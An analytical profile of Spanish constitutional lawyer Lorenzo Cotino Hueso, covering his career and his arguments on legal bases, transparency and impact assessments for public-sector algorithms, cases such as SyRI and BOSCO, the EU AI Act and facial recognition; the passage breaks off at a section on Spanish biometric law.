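# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso on the EU AI Act and algorithmic public administration

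## Career, research networks and early work on ethics and law

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who studies what public authorities may do with automated systems. Tax offices, labour inspectorates and health services use software to choose whom to inspect, rank applicants or close a file with no official involved. Cotino examines what law must exist before they do this and what the people affected can demand. He has held a chair in constitutional law at the Universitat de València since 2017. In February 2025 he became president of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), the independent authority that enforces data protection law.

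His 1,247-page doctoral thesis of 2000 was on a different subject, the constitutional position of the armed forces. According to his *Curriculum Vitae académico de Lorenzo Cotino Hueso*, he was a substitute judge from 2000 to 2019 in the administrative chamber of the Valencian high court, which hears disputes between citizens and public bodies. He estimates that he produced around a thousand judgments there. In December 2015 he joined the region's transparency council, which rules on complaints from people who asked a public body for information and did not receive it.

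The previous president's term ended in 2019, and the Supreme Court annulled a first attempt to replace her. A technical commission then chose Cotino from nearly a dozen candidates, and he appeared before the justice committee of the lower house on 19 February 2025. In the record published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2025), he cites his years as a judge as evidence that he is independent and knows how to apply law outside the "ivory tower". He also told the committee about his nine years of consultancy on data protection, big data and AI. King Felipe VI signed the appointment six days after the hearing, in *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero* (BOE, 2025).

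### Networks and funded projects

Cotino has done much of his work in digital law by organising other people. In 2004 he founded Derecho TICs, a Spanish network of specialists in the law of information and communication technologies, which he has coordinated since. It runs a website and holds free congresses and seminars, which often lead to books. In 2019 he co-founded DAIA, a network of administrative lawyers who work on AI. In a short CV, he lists posts as director of privacy and head of the areas of regulation and rights at OdiseIA, a national association concerned with the social and ethical impact of AI. He also lists work as legal coordinator in three AI projects, GuIA, GAIA X and IndesIA.

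From 2020 to 2022 he led a state-funded project on rights and guarantees against automated decisions, with eleven researchers and a budget of €25,410. During the project, he co-edited a book on big data and AI in smart cities and public services, and coordinated a commentary on Spain's Digital Rights Charter. A much larger Valencian grant, on the regulation of the digital transformation, supported his 2019 article on AI ethics. He has also had agreements with partners including the Valencian government and the technology company Indra to draft local and regional rules. A treatise on the AI Act by thirty-eight authors came later.

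### The law a reader needs

Spanish law distinguishes a statute, which parliament passes, from an administrative regulation (*reglamento*), which the executive issues and which ranks below a statute. The Constitution requires a statute to set the rules on how people exercise their fundamental rights, so a minister cannot restrict such a right by order. In cases of urgent need, the government can issue a decree-law, which has the force of a statute but which the lower house must then confirm or repeal.

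In Spanish law, automated administrative action is an act that a public body carries out entirely by electronic means, with no official directly involved (Article 41 of Law 40/2015). It need not involve AI; a program that issues certificates by a simple rule also qualifies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" has been a continuing problem, because a decision may fall outside the rule if an official simply clicks "accept".

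The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems subject to duties such as risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. As Cotino Hueso explained in *Encuesta* (2025), a law journal's survey on AI and fundamental rights, a system is high-risk if it is part of a product that is already dangerous, or if it substantially influences decisions for one of about twenty-five listed purposes in areas such as education, employment, public benefits and policing. Certain other uses, such as deepfakes, must be disclosed, and the Act relies mainly on voluntary codes for the rest.

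### What an ethics code can do

Cotino began writing about AI before the AI Act existed. His first work on it, *Big data e inteligencia artificial* (2017), approached the subject from the standpoint of fundamental rights, and a long article in early 2019 classified the risks of big data, AI and robotics and the possible legal responses. That spring, companies, parliaments and expert groups were issuing ethical principles. One European project, AI4People, had counted forty-seven and reduced them to five: four from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy and be just) and a fifth, be explainable.

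In *Ética en el diseño para el desarrollo de una inteligencia artificial*, Cotino Hueso admitted that, as a jurist, he was sceptical of ethical principles for AI. He noted that a Spanish constitutional lawyer already starts from dignity and fundamental rights, and may find such principles commonplace. He still thought them useful, because law mostly reacts after a breach, whereas an ethics committee can stop a project at the design stage, even a lawful one that society would not accept. He added that ethical codes suit firms and professions that regulate themselves, help interpret vague legal rules and can serve as a first draft for later legislation.

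His model was the public-integrity policy that governments had adopted against corruption. Such a policy includes a code, training, a body that supervises compliance, and consequences for breach. He repeated the warning of Jean-Marc Sauvé, who had chaired a French commission on conflicts of interest, that people must not be left in "ethical solitude". He also openly made a commercial argument that because Europe was behind in patents and investment and could not give up its standards on rights, it might as well sell trustworthy AI as a brand.

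In the 2019 article, Cotino held that a legal response was also necessary, but he was not very definite about where binding law must take over. He ended with a phrase from Lope de Vega, saying it was time to pass "from the muses to the theatre", meaning from generic principles to concrete rules on content, organisation and procedure. But his main example of such rules was the voluntary checklist in the EU expert group's guidelines, which had grown from 82 questions in the draft to 147 in the final version.

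### COVID-19 apps: the line becomes clearer

In the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, governments wanted contact-tracing phone apps and health authorities wanted to pool data from many sources. Cotino Hueso (2020), in *Inteligencia artificial, big data y aplicaciones contra la COVID-19*, began by rejecting the choice between privacy and health as dangerous and even demagogic. Constitutional law has methods for reconciling rights, and engineers can often design a tool to do its job less intrusively.

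He then took three questions in an order that recurs in his later writing. The first was whether European law permits the processing at all. It does, because the GDPR has several grounds for handling health data in an epidemic without consent. The second was whether a national rule authorises the processing, which most of those grounds require. The third, and most important, was whether that rule is good enough. He argued that for mass and lasting measures, the statute and not an administrative regulation must contain the basic elements, the conditions for restricting the right and, above all, the safeguards. He relied on a May 2019 judgment about political parties that profile voters (STC 76/2019), in which the Constitutional Court held that the legislator cannot leave the safeguards to a later rule.

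Spain did badly on that test. A ministerial order of March 2020 had commissioned the first apps on the basis of a 1986 health statute written in very general terms. A decree-law in June required transport companies and other establishments to hand over contact details for tracing. Cotino thought the emergency and the Constitutional Court's tolerance could justify using a decree-law, but he objected that this one lacked a precise list of data, narrow purposes and specific safeguards, and did not cover tracing apps.

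He contrasted this with the French law of May 2020, whose article on health data ran to about 1,500 words. The article named four purposes, limited the processing to six months and provided for parliamentary control, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it. He wrote that the Spanish text would surely have failed the Council's review.

The comparison with France is fair for health databases but weaker for apps. As his own article notes, the French provision expressly excluded apps, and France launched its own with the backing of its data protection authority but no specific statute. France was therefore no model on the point where he found Spain most deficient. His broader claim that good design can maximise both public health and rights also remained only half proven. The decentralised protocol that Spain adopted was a serious engineering effort to protect privacy, but the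 AEPD doubted that tracing apps worked in general, and by July Cotino himself was describing the Spanish one as an apparent fiasco.

### The Digital Rights Charter as a test

Spain's 2018 data protection statute (Organic Law 3/2018) already had a title on digital rights. In June 2020, the government set up an expert group to draft a separate, non-binding charter with new rights, including some that responded to AI (ESMARTCITY, 2020). Cotino contributed from outside the group. In the public consultation that December, he and five co-authors submitted the DAIA network's proposals for improving the draft in *Carta de Derechos digitales y sector público* (Cerrillo, Gamero and colleagues, 2020).

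The Charter of 2021 calls for non-discrimination, traceability, explainability and human oversight throughout an AI system's life. It extends the guarantees of GDPR Article 22, including human review, to decisions that are not solely automated, which would close the gap described above. It also calls for public bodies to carry out an impact assessment whenever they design algorithms for automated or semi-automated decisions.

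The Charter of Digital Rights has no legal force, so a citizen cannot win a case by citing it alone, and an agency that ignores it breaks no law. In *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, the 2022 commentary he coordinated, Cotino Hueso wrote that the Charter's future lay with legislators and courts. His 2024 unit for a distance-learning course for judges, also titled *La Carta de Derechos Digitales*, covers the Charter right by right.

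In his survey answers of December 2024, when he was still writing as a professor, Cotino Hueso said the Charter had influenced the European declaration of digital rights of 2022 and an Ibero-American charter of 2023. He thought it laid down the basic elements of a possible constitutional reform but lacked legal rank and concrete rules. He feared a repeat of the digital rights of 2018, which had neither the symbolic weight of a constitutional text nor enough detailed regulation to change anything.

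The Charter states that an impact assessment "will be necessary" when public bodies design decision algorithms. Spain's equal-treatment statute, Law 15/2022, adopted the idea but says only that impact assessments "will be promoted", wording that Cotino noted was soft. The Charter therefore influenced legislation, as he had hoped an ethical text might, but the statute dropped the obligation. One clause is thin evidence about soft law in general, though it fits his view that a declaration of principles achieves little until a legislator is willing to write the duty into law.

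### Harm to groups

Cotino had also wanted the Charter to include a section called "guarantees of social impact". His argument for it is probably the most distinctive part of his early work, though he openly acknowledges drawing on others, above all Alessandro Mantelero and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem.

Cotino Hueso concludes that lawyers need a notion of social damage, comparable to environmental damage, and must assess a system's continuous operation on a mass scale as well as the individual file. Lawyers are used to thinking of a fundamental right as one person's protection against an intruder. Someone whose house the police search unlawfully knows it happened, can show the damage and can go to court. But an algorithm that steers school places or hospital resources may shift each person's chances by too little to notice or prove, while having a large effect on a district or an age group. It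 can also sort people into groups that no anti-discrimination law lists, because they are derived from patterns in the data, and no single member of such a group has much of a case.

Cotino Hueso bases his argument on what constitutional lawyers call the objective dimension of fundamental rights: rights give individuals claims, but they are also principles that oblige the state to organise itself so that they are respected in practice. He uses this idea to argue for collective lawsuits, prior risk assessment, and public participation before a system goes into use. Some of these measures already exist. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a consumer association may sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from a victim, where national law allows it. Public participation is less developed. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention only commits states to endeavour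 to hold public consultations, as appropriate, and in his course for judges Cotino Hueso found that the Charter had added little on participation rights.

He repeated the argument to the justice committee of the Congreso de los Diputados in February 2025, when he was still a candidate for office at the agency. He said that the impact of new technologies is usually imperceptible to individuals but not collectively, so the law should begin to regulate "in a collective key", with mechanisms for participation. He also said he preferred prevention to cure, but conceded that prevention is very costly and that Europe was perhaps regulating too much.

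A critic could question his example, the effect of technology on democracy. Two months earlier he had written that nobody had yet proved with full reliability that disinformation campaigns, with or without AI, decided any particular election. If the individual harm is invisible and the collective harm is disputed, a court has little basis for a ruling. His argument is stronger for public services, where a statistician can compare how a system treats different neighbourhoods. Even there, someone has to decide how large a difference counts as damage and who may sue over it. Environmental law settled who may sue by giving associations standing of their own, but it needed numerical limits on pollutants to settle what counts as damage. Cotino has not proposed equivalent limits for algorithms in either the survey or the hearing.

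## When public bodies decide by algorithm: legal basis and transparency

Cotino offers a way to work out how strictly the law should treat a particular system, rather than numerical limits. He set it out in *Los usos de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, published in the first issue of *Revista Canaria de Administración Pública* in June 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. He includes every computer system that applies a formula to data, however simple, and generally any other automated system. He does not start from a definition of AI because more than fifty-five were in circulation.

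His reason is practical, since a poor choice of data or an error in a simple formula can spoil a decision even if an official signs it. He accepts that risk grows with complexity, above all in systems that predict or learn, because it may be impossible to justify why they treated two people differently. But he wants to include all systems in the discussion first and work out the specific rules for each afterwards. *Una panorámica de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024) presents this inclusive concept as a way to avoid gaps while scholars classify systems as they see fit. A 2022 Valencian statute takes the same inclusive approach and requires public bodies to publish their "algorithmic or AI systems".

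### What gives a system legal weight

The most important factor is what is at stake in the system's use. Cotino borrows a distinction between error and impact. An error rate of 0.1% is more serious if the errors keep people in prison than if they give free theatre tickets to the wrong applicants. A system that decides about a named person normally matters more than one that proposes bus timetables, although he repeats his point about effects on whole groups. Scale also matters. He thinks the law should tolerate much less error from a program than from one official if the program will repeat the same mistake in thousands or millions of files and the mistaken decisions then become data for the next program.

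Cotino starts from the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. According to a European Commission study he cites, about a third of public-sector AI systems would be high-risk, compared with about 10% of all AI systems. But he thought the list was too short and called it "inadmissible" that the draft left out systems for pursuing fraud and for tax, social security and labour inspection.

The last variable is the degree of automation. Cotino uses researcher Ulrik Roehl's six-level scale, which runs from an official with a word processor to a self-learning system that decides alone. He finds the scale useful but incomplete, because a fully automatic result can feed into a procedure that a human formally concludes. So he also looks at the kind of decision. A program that applies a rule with one fixed answer is the least worrying. The danger increases when the rule leaves room for technical judgment,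 and increases further when it involves political discretion or vague legal concepts.

Among actual uses, he ranks systems that select people or firms for inspection highest, above those that award grants and contracts, and systems that inform the public about its rights lowest.

### From purchase to appeal

The legal rules change over the life of a system. Adopting one sometimes produces a document that a lawyer can challenge. For fully automated administrative action, Article 41 of Law 40/2015 requires a public body to name in advance who will specify, program, supervise and, where appropriate, audit the system, and who is responsible for it on appeal. The central administration and Catalonia must also issue a resolution authorising the system. If a public body buys the system, procurement law lets it inspect the work, reject it, or impose penalties, and the supplier is liable for errors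 that harm third parties.

The law is harder to apply to a system's design. Cotino Hueso expects most of the illegality to come from design choices, such as which data to use and where to set thresholds. Officials rarely record these choices in a formal act, and the power to make them is usually implicit in a body's general functions. He argues that the law applies to them even without a formal act. A design that departs from the rules governing it is unlawful, just as it is unlawful for an official to make an exception to a general rule for one case, and failing to test a system can count as unlawful inaction.

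Cotino argues that the use of an AI system needs more legal rules as the stakes rise. A system that punishes people or restricts their rights needs detailed rules, while one that widens access to health care or education needs fewer. If the system processes personal data, as most do, he holds that the public body generally needs a statute, not just an administrative regulation. Consent can seldom replace the statute, because citizens and authorities have unequal power. For specially protected data, such as health data, the statute must also show that an essential public interest justifies the particular processing and, as he had argued about the pandemic measures, contain its own safeguards. He found it hard to think of any Spanish public AI system that met these requirements.

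Cotino's requirement is stricter than the GDPR's, whose preamble says that a legal basis need not always be an act of parliament. He derives this requirement from Spanish constitutional case law. A court that read those cases more narrowly would accept many systems that he considers unlawful.

Cotino is more relaxed about automation itself. The Italian administrative lawyer Diana-Urania Galetta would allow software only in the preparatory stages, with a person making every decision that affects someone outside the administration. Cotino disagrees where the rules leave little discretion. In those cases, if the legal and technical support is good enough, he thinks people should supervise how the system works in general and need to check individual decisions only when the person affected complains.

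Cotino most wants to drop formalities when people challenge the results. Spanish procedural law is organised around acts, general provisions and resolutions, and a citizen normally cannot appeal against an intermediate step. An alert that sends an inspector to a particular shop may fit none of these categories, or may count as an intermediate step. Cotino wants judges to "draw back the veil" and ask how far the system influenced the outcome, regardless of what the stage at which it ran is called or whether an official signed at the end. To avoid the problem, he also suggests using the special procedure for fundamental rights, data protection law, and claims for damage caused by a public service. All of these still depend on the person finding out that a system was involved.

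### Are public algorithms administrative regulations?

Andrés Boix Palop, an administrative lawyer at Cotino's university, proposed a more direct solution in 2020. He argued that the algorithms public bodies use to make decisions are administrative regulations. Like a general rule, a program determines the outcome of thousands of cases in advance, so the government should adopt it with the guarantees that apply to such rules. Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, has since restated the argument as a matter of the rule of law, and treats full algorithmic transparency as part of minimum due process.

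Alejandro Huergo Lora, of the University of Oviedo, is the main opponent. His *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública* describes fields where the rules are so dense that each case has only one lawful answer. He argues that a program that calculates the amount of a grant from those rules finds that answer without adding a rule of its own, and that a wrong result is unlawful because it breaches the statute. Huergo sees more risk in predictive systems because they add content that the legislator never wrote, and Cotino agrees. But Huergo has also written that tools for choosing whom to inspect have almost no legal relevance, and Cotino disagrees with that.

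Whether the law treats a program as a regulation or as a tool affects how people can get access to it and what they can challenge. The government must put a draft regulation through a set procedure, normally with public consultation, and publish the final text before it can bind anyone. Citizens can then challenge the regulation itself, or wait and challenge it when an official applies it to them. If a program is only a tool, people must ask for it under transparency law, which has exceptions, and can appeal only against the decision in their own case. *La actuación administrativa algorítmica* (Tahirí Moreno, 2025) proposes a third option, which is to treat algorithmic decisions as administrative acts. Italy's Council of State had done something similar in 2019, when it called a public algorithm a "computerised administrative act" and held that judges must be able to know and review it fully.

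Cotino Hueso compares the debate over whether algorithms are regulations to arguing about the sex of angels. An algorithm can be part of an authority's internal workings and also part of a decision, so he would assess each case individually. He wants the consequences that would follow from treating algorithms as regulations, above all transparency and participation, and thinks new legislation and a more up-to-date reading of existing law can deliver them without changing what a regulation is.

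That pragmatism leaves Cotino dependent on a legislator that he accuses of neglecting its duties, whereas Boix's classification would immediately bring publication and a direct challenge under existing law. On Cotino's premises, however, the classification would achieve less than it seems to, because he requires a statute for most systems that use personal data, and an administrative regulation would not be one.

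### SyRI: the stage before the decision

Cotino's best evidence against Huergo on inspections is the Dutch case about SyRI, a government system that combined data from many agencies to find possible fraud in benefits, subsidies and taxes. SyRI produced risk reports, each marking a person or company as worth investigating. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

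Cotino analysed the judgment in his chapter of *Repensando la Administración pública* (Ramió, Criado and colleagues, 2021). The legislation listed seventeen categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. The legislation also had serious safeguards. A separate body replaced names with codes before the first selection, officials had to destroy the data of people not selected within four weeks, and risk reports were kept for two years at most. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need.

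The system failed mainly because nobody outside the government could check it. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt, and it did not tell people that it had processed their data. The judges could not verify how the system reached its results, and did not see how a person could contest a risk report. They also criticised the lack of an independent review beforehand.

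SyRI only picked out candidates for investigation and imposed no penalties, but the court still found that a risk report affected people significantly. Cotino uses this finding to argue against what he calls the "flight from administrative law", in which an authority places its software in the preparatory phase and then treats the usual guarantees as inapplicable. His clearest example is the Spanish tax rules, which keep the computer tools that select taxpayers for inspection confidential and rule out any appeal against the selection.

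The ruling is persuasive on that point, but it came from a court of first instance, and other judges have been more lenient. Cotino compares it with a French decision of December 2019, in which the Constitutional Council let tax and customs authorities collect data from online platforms for a three-year trial period. The French law excluded facial recognition, required the deletion of sensitive or irrelevant data within five days, and allowed no proceedings without an individual assessment by officials. Mass analysis can therefore pass constitutional review if the legislature writes the limits into the law.

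### The German standard for statutes

On 16 February 2023, the German Constitutional Court ruled on how much a statute must contain, striking down provisions of two police laws, from Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws let the police link their databases and analyse them automatically to prevent crime. Hesse used its platform, hessenDATA, in about 14,000 cases a year, while Hamburg had not put its law into practice.

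Cotino Hueso (2023) explains the judges' reasoning in detail in *Una regulación legal y de calidad para los análisis automatizados de datos*. The judges accepted the aim, since the police face more data than people can sort by hand. But they held that automated analysis is an intrusion in addition to the original collection, because it produces new knowledge about people. Its seriousness depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method. An open search for statistical anomalies intrudes more than a search that starts from a known fact, and software that rates how dangerous a person is intrudes more still. The two laws limited neither the data nor the methods, so the police could build full profiles with a click, even of witnesses.

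According to the court, the legislator may leave technical details to published administrative rules, but the statute itself must specify which databases the police may include, how far they may automate the analysis, and what danger justifies it.

Cotino argues that Spanish legislation falls far short of these requirements in both policing and tax. He concludes that each system of mass automated processing needs its own precise statute, and that the AI Act's general safeguards can make this legislative task easier but cannot replace it. He adds that the lack of a sound statute threatens enforcement as well as privacy, since the authorities risk losing their cases if a court annuls what they did with the system.

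Cotino also thinks the judgment may be too strict, and objects that the court excluded self-learning systems without much justification. But the passages he quotes deal only with what a legislator must write into the law to make the intrusion less serious, so that the system can be used on weaker grounds. His extension of the standard to the whole public sector also needs care. The German judges graded their demands by the seriousness of the intrusion, as Cotino does with his own variables, so a program that checks entitlement to a discount would not have to meet every requirement that applies to a police platform.

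### BOSCO: seven years for the source code

BOSCO, which belongs to Spain's ministry for ecological transition, is such a program. Electricity companies use it to check whether an applicant qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for poorer and otherwise vulnerable households. A royal decree and a ministerial order of 2017 set the criteria, and the data include income, family situation, disability and whether the person is a victim of gender violence. Civio, a transparency foundation, recalls in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that it had shown the program refused the discount to people entitled to it.

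In 2018 Civio asked for the program's technical specification, test results and source code, and any other document that explained how it worked. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) recounts that the national transparency council granted everything except the code in February 2019. A central administrative court upheld that refusal in December 2021, and the National Court upheld it again in April 2024.

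The National Court held that the state can own intellectual property in its programs, and that this alone was enough to dismiss the appeal. It also gave security as a reason, citing a report by the head of the technical unit that ran BOSCO. The report warned that an attacker could study the code, find an unknown weakness and reach personal data in this and other databases, or even use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio had offered no expert evidence against it. The judges also agreed with the government's lawyer that the program was only a tool within a procedure, and that citizens could therefore still have the legality of each decision reviewed.

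Cotino had taken the opposite side. In a talk on access to public algorithms, Bonet (2026) highlights Cotino's work on algorithmic transparency and on BOSCO among the writings that had already defended a constitutional and legal duty to disclose. The "only a tool" argument is clearly an example of the formalism Cotino rejects. It also fits the facts of BOSCO poorly, because an applicant who appeals learns only about their own refusal, while a fault in the program repeats the refusal for everyone in the same position.

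On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered the government to hand over the code. By then the transparency council had withdrawn its defence of the refusal, and Civio had added a fallback request for only the part of the code that takes the decision. The court weighed the competing interests. The transparency statute requires any limit on access to be justified and proportionate in the particular case, taking into account any overriding interest in disclosure. The National Court had accepted intellectual property as sufficient by itself, but the Supreme Court, as Civio (2025) reports, held that neither intellectual property nor security is an absolute limit. It also held that access to public information is a constitutional right that an individual can enforce, and more than a principle to guide the administration.

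The result fits Cotino's position well, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the judgment. He had been president of the AEPD for seven months when it came out.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Cotino's requests show what he thinks disclosure should include. In July 2020 he sent the Valencian government seventeen questions about SALER, its early-warning system for irregularities in contracts and subsidies. As he recounts in the book by Ramió and colleagues, he asked for the risk indicators, the weight of each, and the score that triggers an alert. He also asked about the quality of the training data, error rates, human oversight and audits.

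His list does not include the source code. A specialist could use the code to check whether BOSCO follows the decree, because the decree contains the criteria. The code would reveal much less about a system that has learned its criteria from data, where the training data and error rates matter more. Code by itself also doesn't give an applicant understandable reasons for a refusal. Quintana, the judge who drafted the BOSCO ruling, has since described giving reasons as a substantive requirement for automated decisions.

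The Valencian government replied within a month that SALER used no AI and made no decisions, so the special transparency duties did not apply, but that anyone could obtain the algorithms on request. The algorithms were simple queries, such as how many contracts one office had given to the same firm for the same purpose. Only one inspector was using the system, and it had led to no investigation. Cotino considered the information very limited but accepted that the system had so far had little or no effect on anyone's rights.

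Cotino thinks different audiences need different information. The general public should be able to see which systems exist, and he argues that the duty to publish an inventory of data processing already requires this. People whose data a system analyses should learn of the analysis even if the system never flags them, a point he takes from The Hague. Auditors and judges need enough detail to test the system.

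Inspection systems are the difficult case. The labour lawyer Adrián Todolí objects that if a company knew the variables and their weights, it could adjust its figures without obeying the law. He would disclose the types of data and require audits, but would not publish the code or the resulting scores. Cotino reports this objection but does not really answer it. He accepts that secrecy will be normal in policing, provided that a statute defines the exceptions and people still receive some minimum information. He has not said which weights and thresholds used in tax and labour inspections the public should see and which should go only to an auditor.

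## The EU AI Act: risk levels, impact assessments and biometric identification

The AI Act treats AI first as a product for sale and only later deals with the people it affects, such as a citizen whose application a program has refused. In *Desentrañando el Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea*, a guide to the final text, Cotino Hueso (2024) explains that the EU fitted AI into the law it already used for lifts, toys and medical devices, a model he admits most lawyers don't know well. Under this model, the manufacturer of a dangerous product must show that it is safe and attach the CE mark before selling it, and authorities then monitor the market.

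Cotino approves of this preventive method, which requires suppliers to build legal compliance into the design and be able to prove it. The method fits his concern about harm that individuals seldom notice. The Act's highest risk level consists of banned uses, which include the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet and social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment.

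He is less satisfied with what the Act gives the people affected. The European Parliament wanted to add rights for them in 2023, but the final text kept only weaker versions. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but it need only take the complaint into account, whereas a data protection authority must handle the complaints it receives. The right to an explanation covers only certain high-risk systems. Cotino Hueso repeats Aurelio López-Tarruella's verdict that these remedies are closer to good intentions than to concrete measures.

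The Act also depends heavily on technical standards. A supplier that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, and in most cases it assesses its own system. The standards were still being prepared when Cotino wrote his guide, so he was praising a preventive system before its practical content was known.

Cotino conceded to the Congreso de los Diputados in February 2025 that Europe was perhaps regulating too much, and added that while others raced to innovate "we are winning the race of regulation". He gave no figures for the cost of prevention and named no duty that he would remove. In his guide, he also leaves open whether the Act will hold back European AI or make Europe a leader in ethical design.

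The Act is complex, with about 108,000 words against 60,000 for the GDPR. Cotino and Pere Simón coordinated a treatise on it, *Tratado del Reglamento de inteligencia artificial de la Unión Europea* (2024). Cotino told the committee that the book had thirty-eight authors, but he counts thirty-four in his presentation of it. He also said that an Italian publisher would bring out an English edition. The book's eight parts cover the international background, the Act's scope and its relation to data protection, banned systems, the classification of high-risk systems, the assessment of those systems, the duties of suppliers and users, systems outside the high-risk class, and supervision and remedies.

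### A town council buys a benefits system

A town council might buy a system that assesses who qualifies for a social benefit. If the system has learned from old files to estimate how much help a household needs, it infers its results from data, as the Act's definition of AI requires. A program that only executes rules written by people, as BOSCO seems to do, may fall outside the Act, even though Cotino's inclusive concept of a public algorithm would cover it.

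The council's system is high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The supplier can't rely on the exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, because the council's system profiles people and the exception never covers listed systems that do. Suppliers that do use the exception must document their reasons and register the system.

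The supplier has most of the legal duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of the training data and write a technical file for the authorities. The system must keep automatic logs, resist errors and attacks, and allow human oversight. The supplier must give the council instructions that state how accurate the system is and when its use is risky. After assessing the system, the supplier attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must continue to monitor the system after the sale and report serious incidents.

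The council must follow the instructions, keep the logs and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. It must register its own use and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it substantially modifies the system, it also takes on the supplier's duties. Companies that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their annual turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

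None of this authorises the council to use the system. Cotino insists that a high-risk label does not make a use lawful, and the preamble to the final Act confirms this. On his argument about legal basis, the council would still need a statute allowing it to process applicants' data in this way.

*Aproximación y claves del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea* (Cotino Hueso, 2024), a published adaptation of the guide, describes the Act as applying in stages over up to six years. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the "omnibus" amendments of 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The six-year period applies to systems that public bodies already use when the duties begin, which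 have until August 2030 to comply. A council that buys a system before the duties begin therefore has the longest time to comply, which is odd for a law based on prevention.

### Two impact assessments

Before it first uses the system, the council must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires one from public bodies, from private firms that provide public services, and from users of certain credit and insurance systems. The council has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system will affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

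The data protection impact assessment is older and already applies. Under the GDPR, the council must describe the processing of personal data, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The two assessments overlap considerably, since the GDPR also refers to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. The main difference is that the GDPR assessment is triggered by the processing of personal data, while the Article 27 assessment is triggered by the use of a high-risk system and expressly covers groups.

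In the benefits case, a data protection study would assess whether the council needs each applicant's medical history and how it protects that information. The wider study should also examine whether the system refuses help to single mothers, or to people who cannot use an online form, more often than to other applicants.

Cotino Hueso called for this wider kind of study before the Act was final. His 2022 article, *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos*, argued for a "multi-risk" analysis that would cover ethical and social effects as well as data protection, and would involve civil society. This suggests one broad study that includes data protection. The Act is more modest. Where the data protection assessment already covers a point, the Article 27 assessment complements it. The council can therefore work from a single file. Cotino also wanted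 the people affected to be consulted, but Article 27 does not require this. His 2024 guide gives the new duty only one sentence, which is surprising given that he had argued for such a study.

### Facial recognition: a ban with many exits

Cotino's preference for regulation meets its strongest opposition over biometric identification. His 2022 article in no. 100 of the law journal *El Cronista del Estado Social y Democrático de Derecho* has a subtitle that translates as "better to regulate well than to ban badly". Facial recognition software turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with others. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored template, while a police camera may compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people in milliseconds. Cotino considers this too different from ordinary video surveillance for the statutes on cameras to authorise it.

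Cotino Hueso writes that hardly any constitutional right is safe from biometric identification systems, because they treat everyone as a suspect and can discourage people from joining demonstrations. Mistakes can also lead to people being wrongly detained. In Buenos Aires, a network of 300 cameras generated ten million queries, and the police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the system misidentified him as a fugitive. A judge suspended the system in April 2022, and a court annulled it that September.

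In his survey of cases, Cotino Hueso reports that British courts accepted police facial recognition in Wales in 2019, but he omits the Court of Appeal's reversal of that result in August 2020. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The appeal judgment would have supported his argument, since it was based on the quality of the rules.

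In its 2021 draft of the AI Act, the Commission claimed to ban biometric identification systems. Cotino called this a false prohibition that went from "no means no" to "yes, we can". The ban covered only real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. The police could still search recorded images later. The ban did not cover workplaces, prisons or border zones, or shops that used the technology for their own security or for marketing. Even where the ban applied, a judge or an independent authority could permit the use for a fairly broad list of purposes.

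The final Act keeps that structure. As Cotino Hueso summarises it, police may use real-time identification to look for victims, prevent serious threats or terrorist attacks, and pursue crimes such as terrorism and human trafficking. They need a prior assessment and an authorisation, with limits on time, place and the people sought. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Systems that are not banned are generally classed as high-risk, although he warns that the two categories are sometimes hard to tell apart.

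In 2022, Cotino Hueso was even more worried about software that reads emotions or sorts people into categories by their faces, because the draft Act required little more than telling people it was being used on them. The legislator later moved closer to his position. The final text bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans biometric categorisation that infers sensitive traits such as political opinions or sexual orientation. It classifies most other systems of both kinds as high-risk.

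### The missing Spanish statute

Data protection law also applies, and like the AI Act it starts from a prohibition. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and for public bodies the exception usually depends on a specific law. A separate EU directive covers the police and allows such processing only where strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards, and normally only where the law authorises it.

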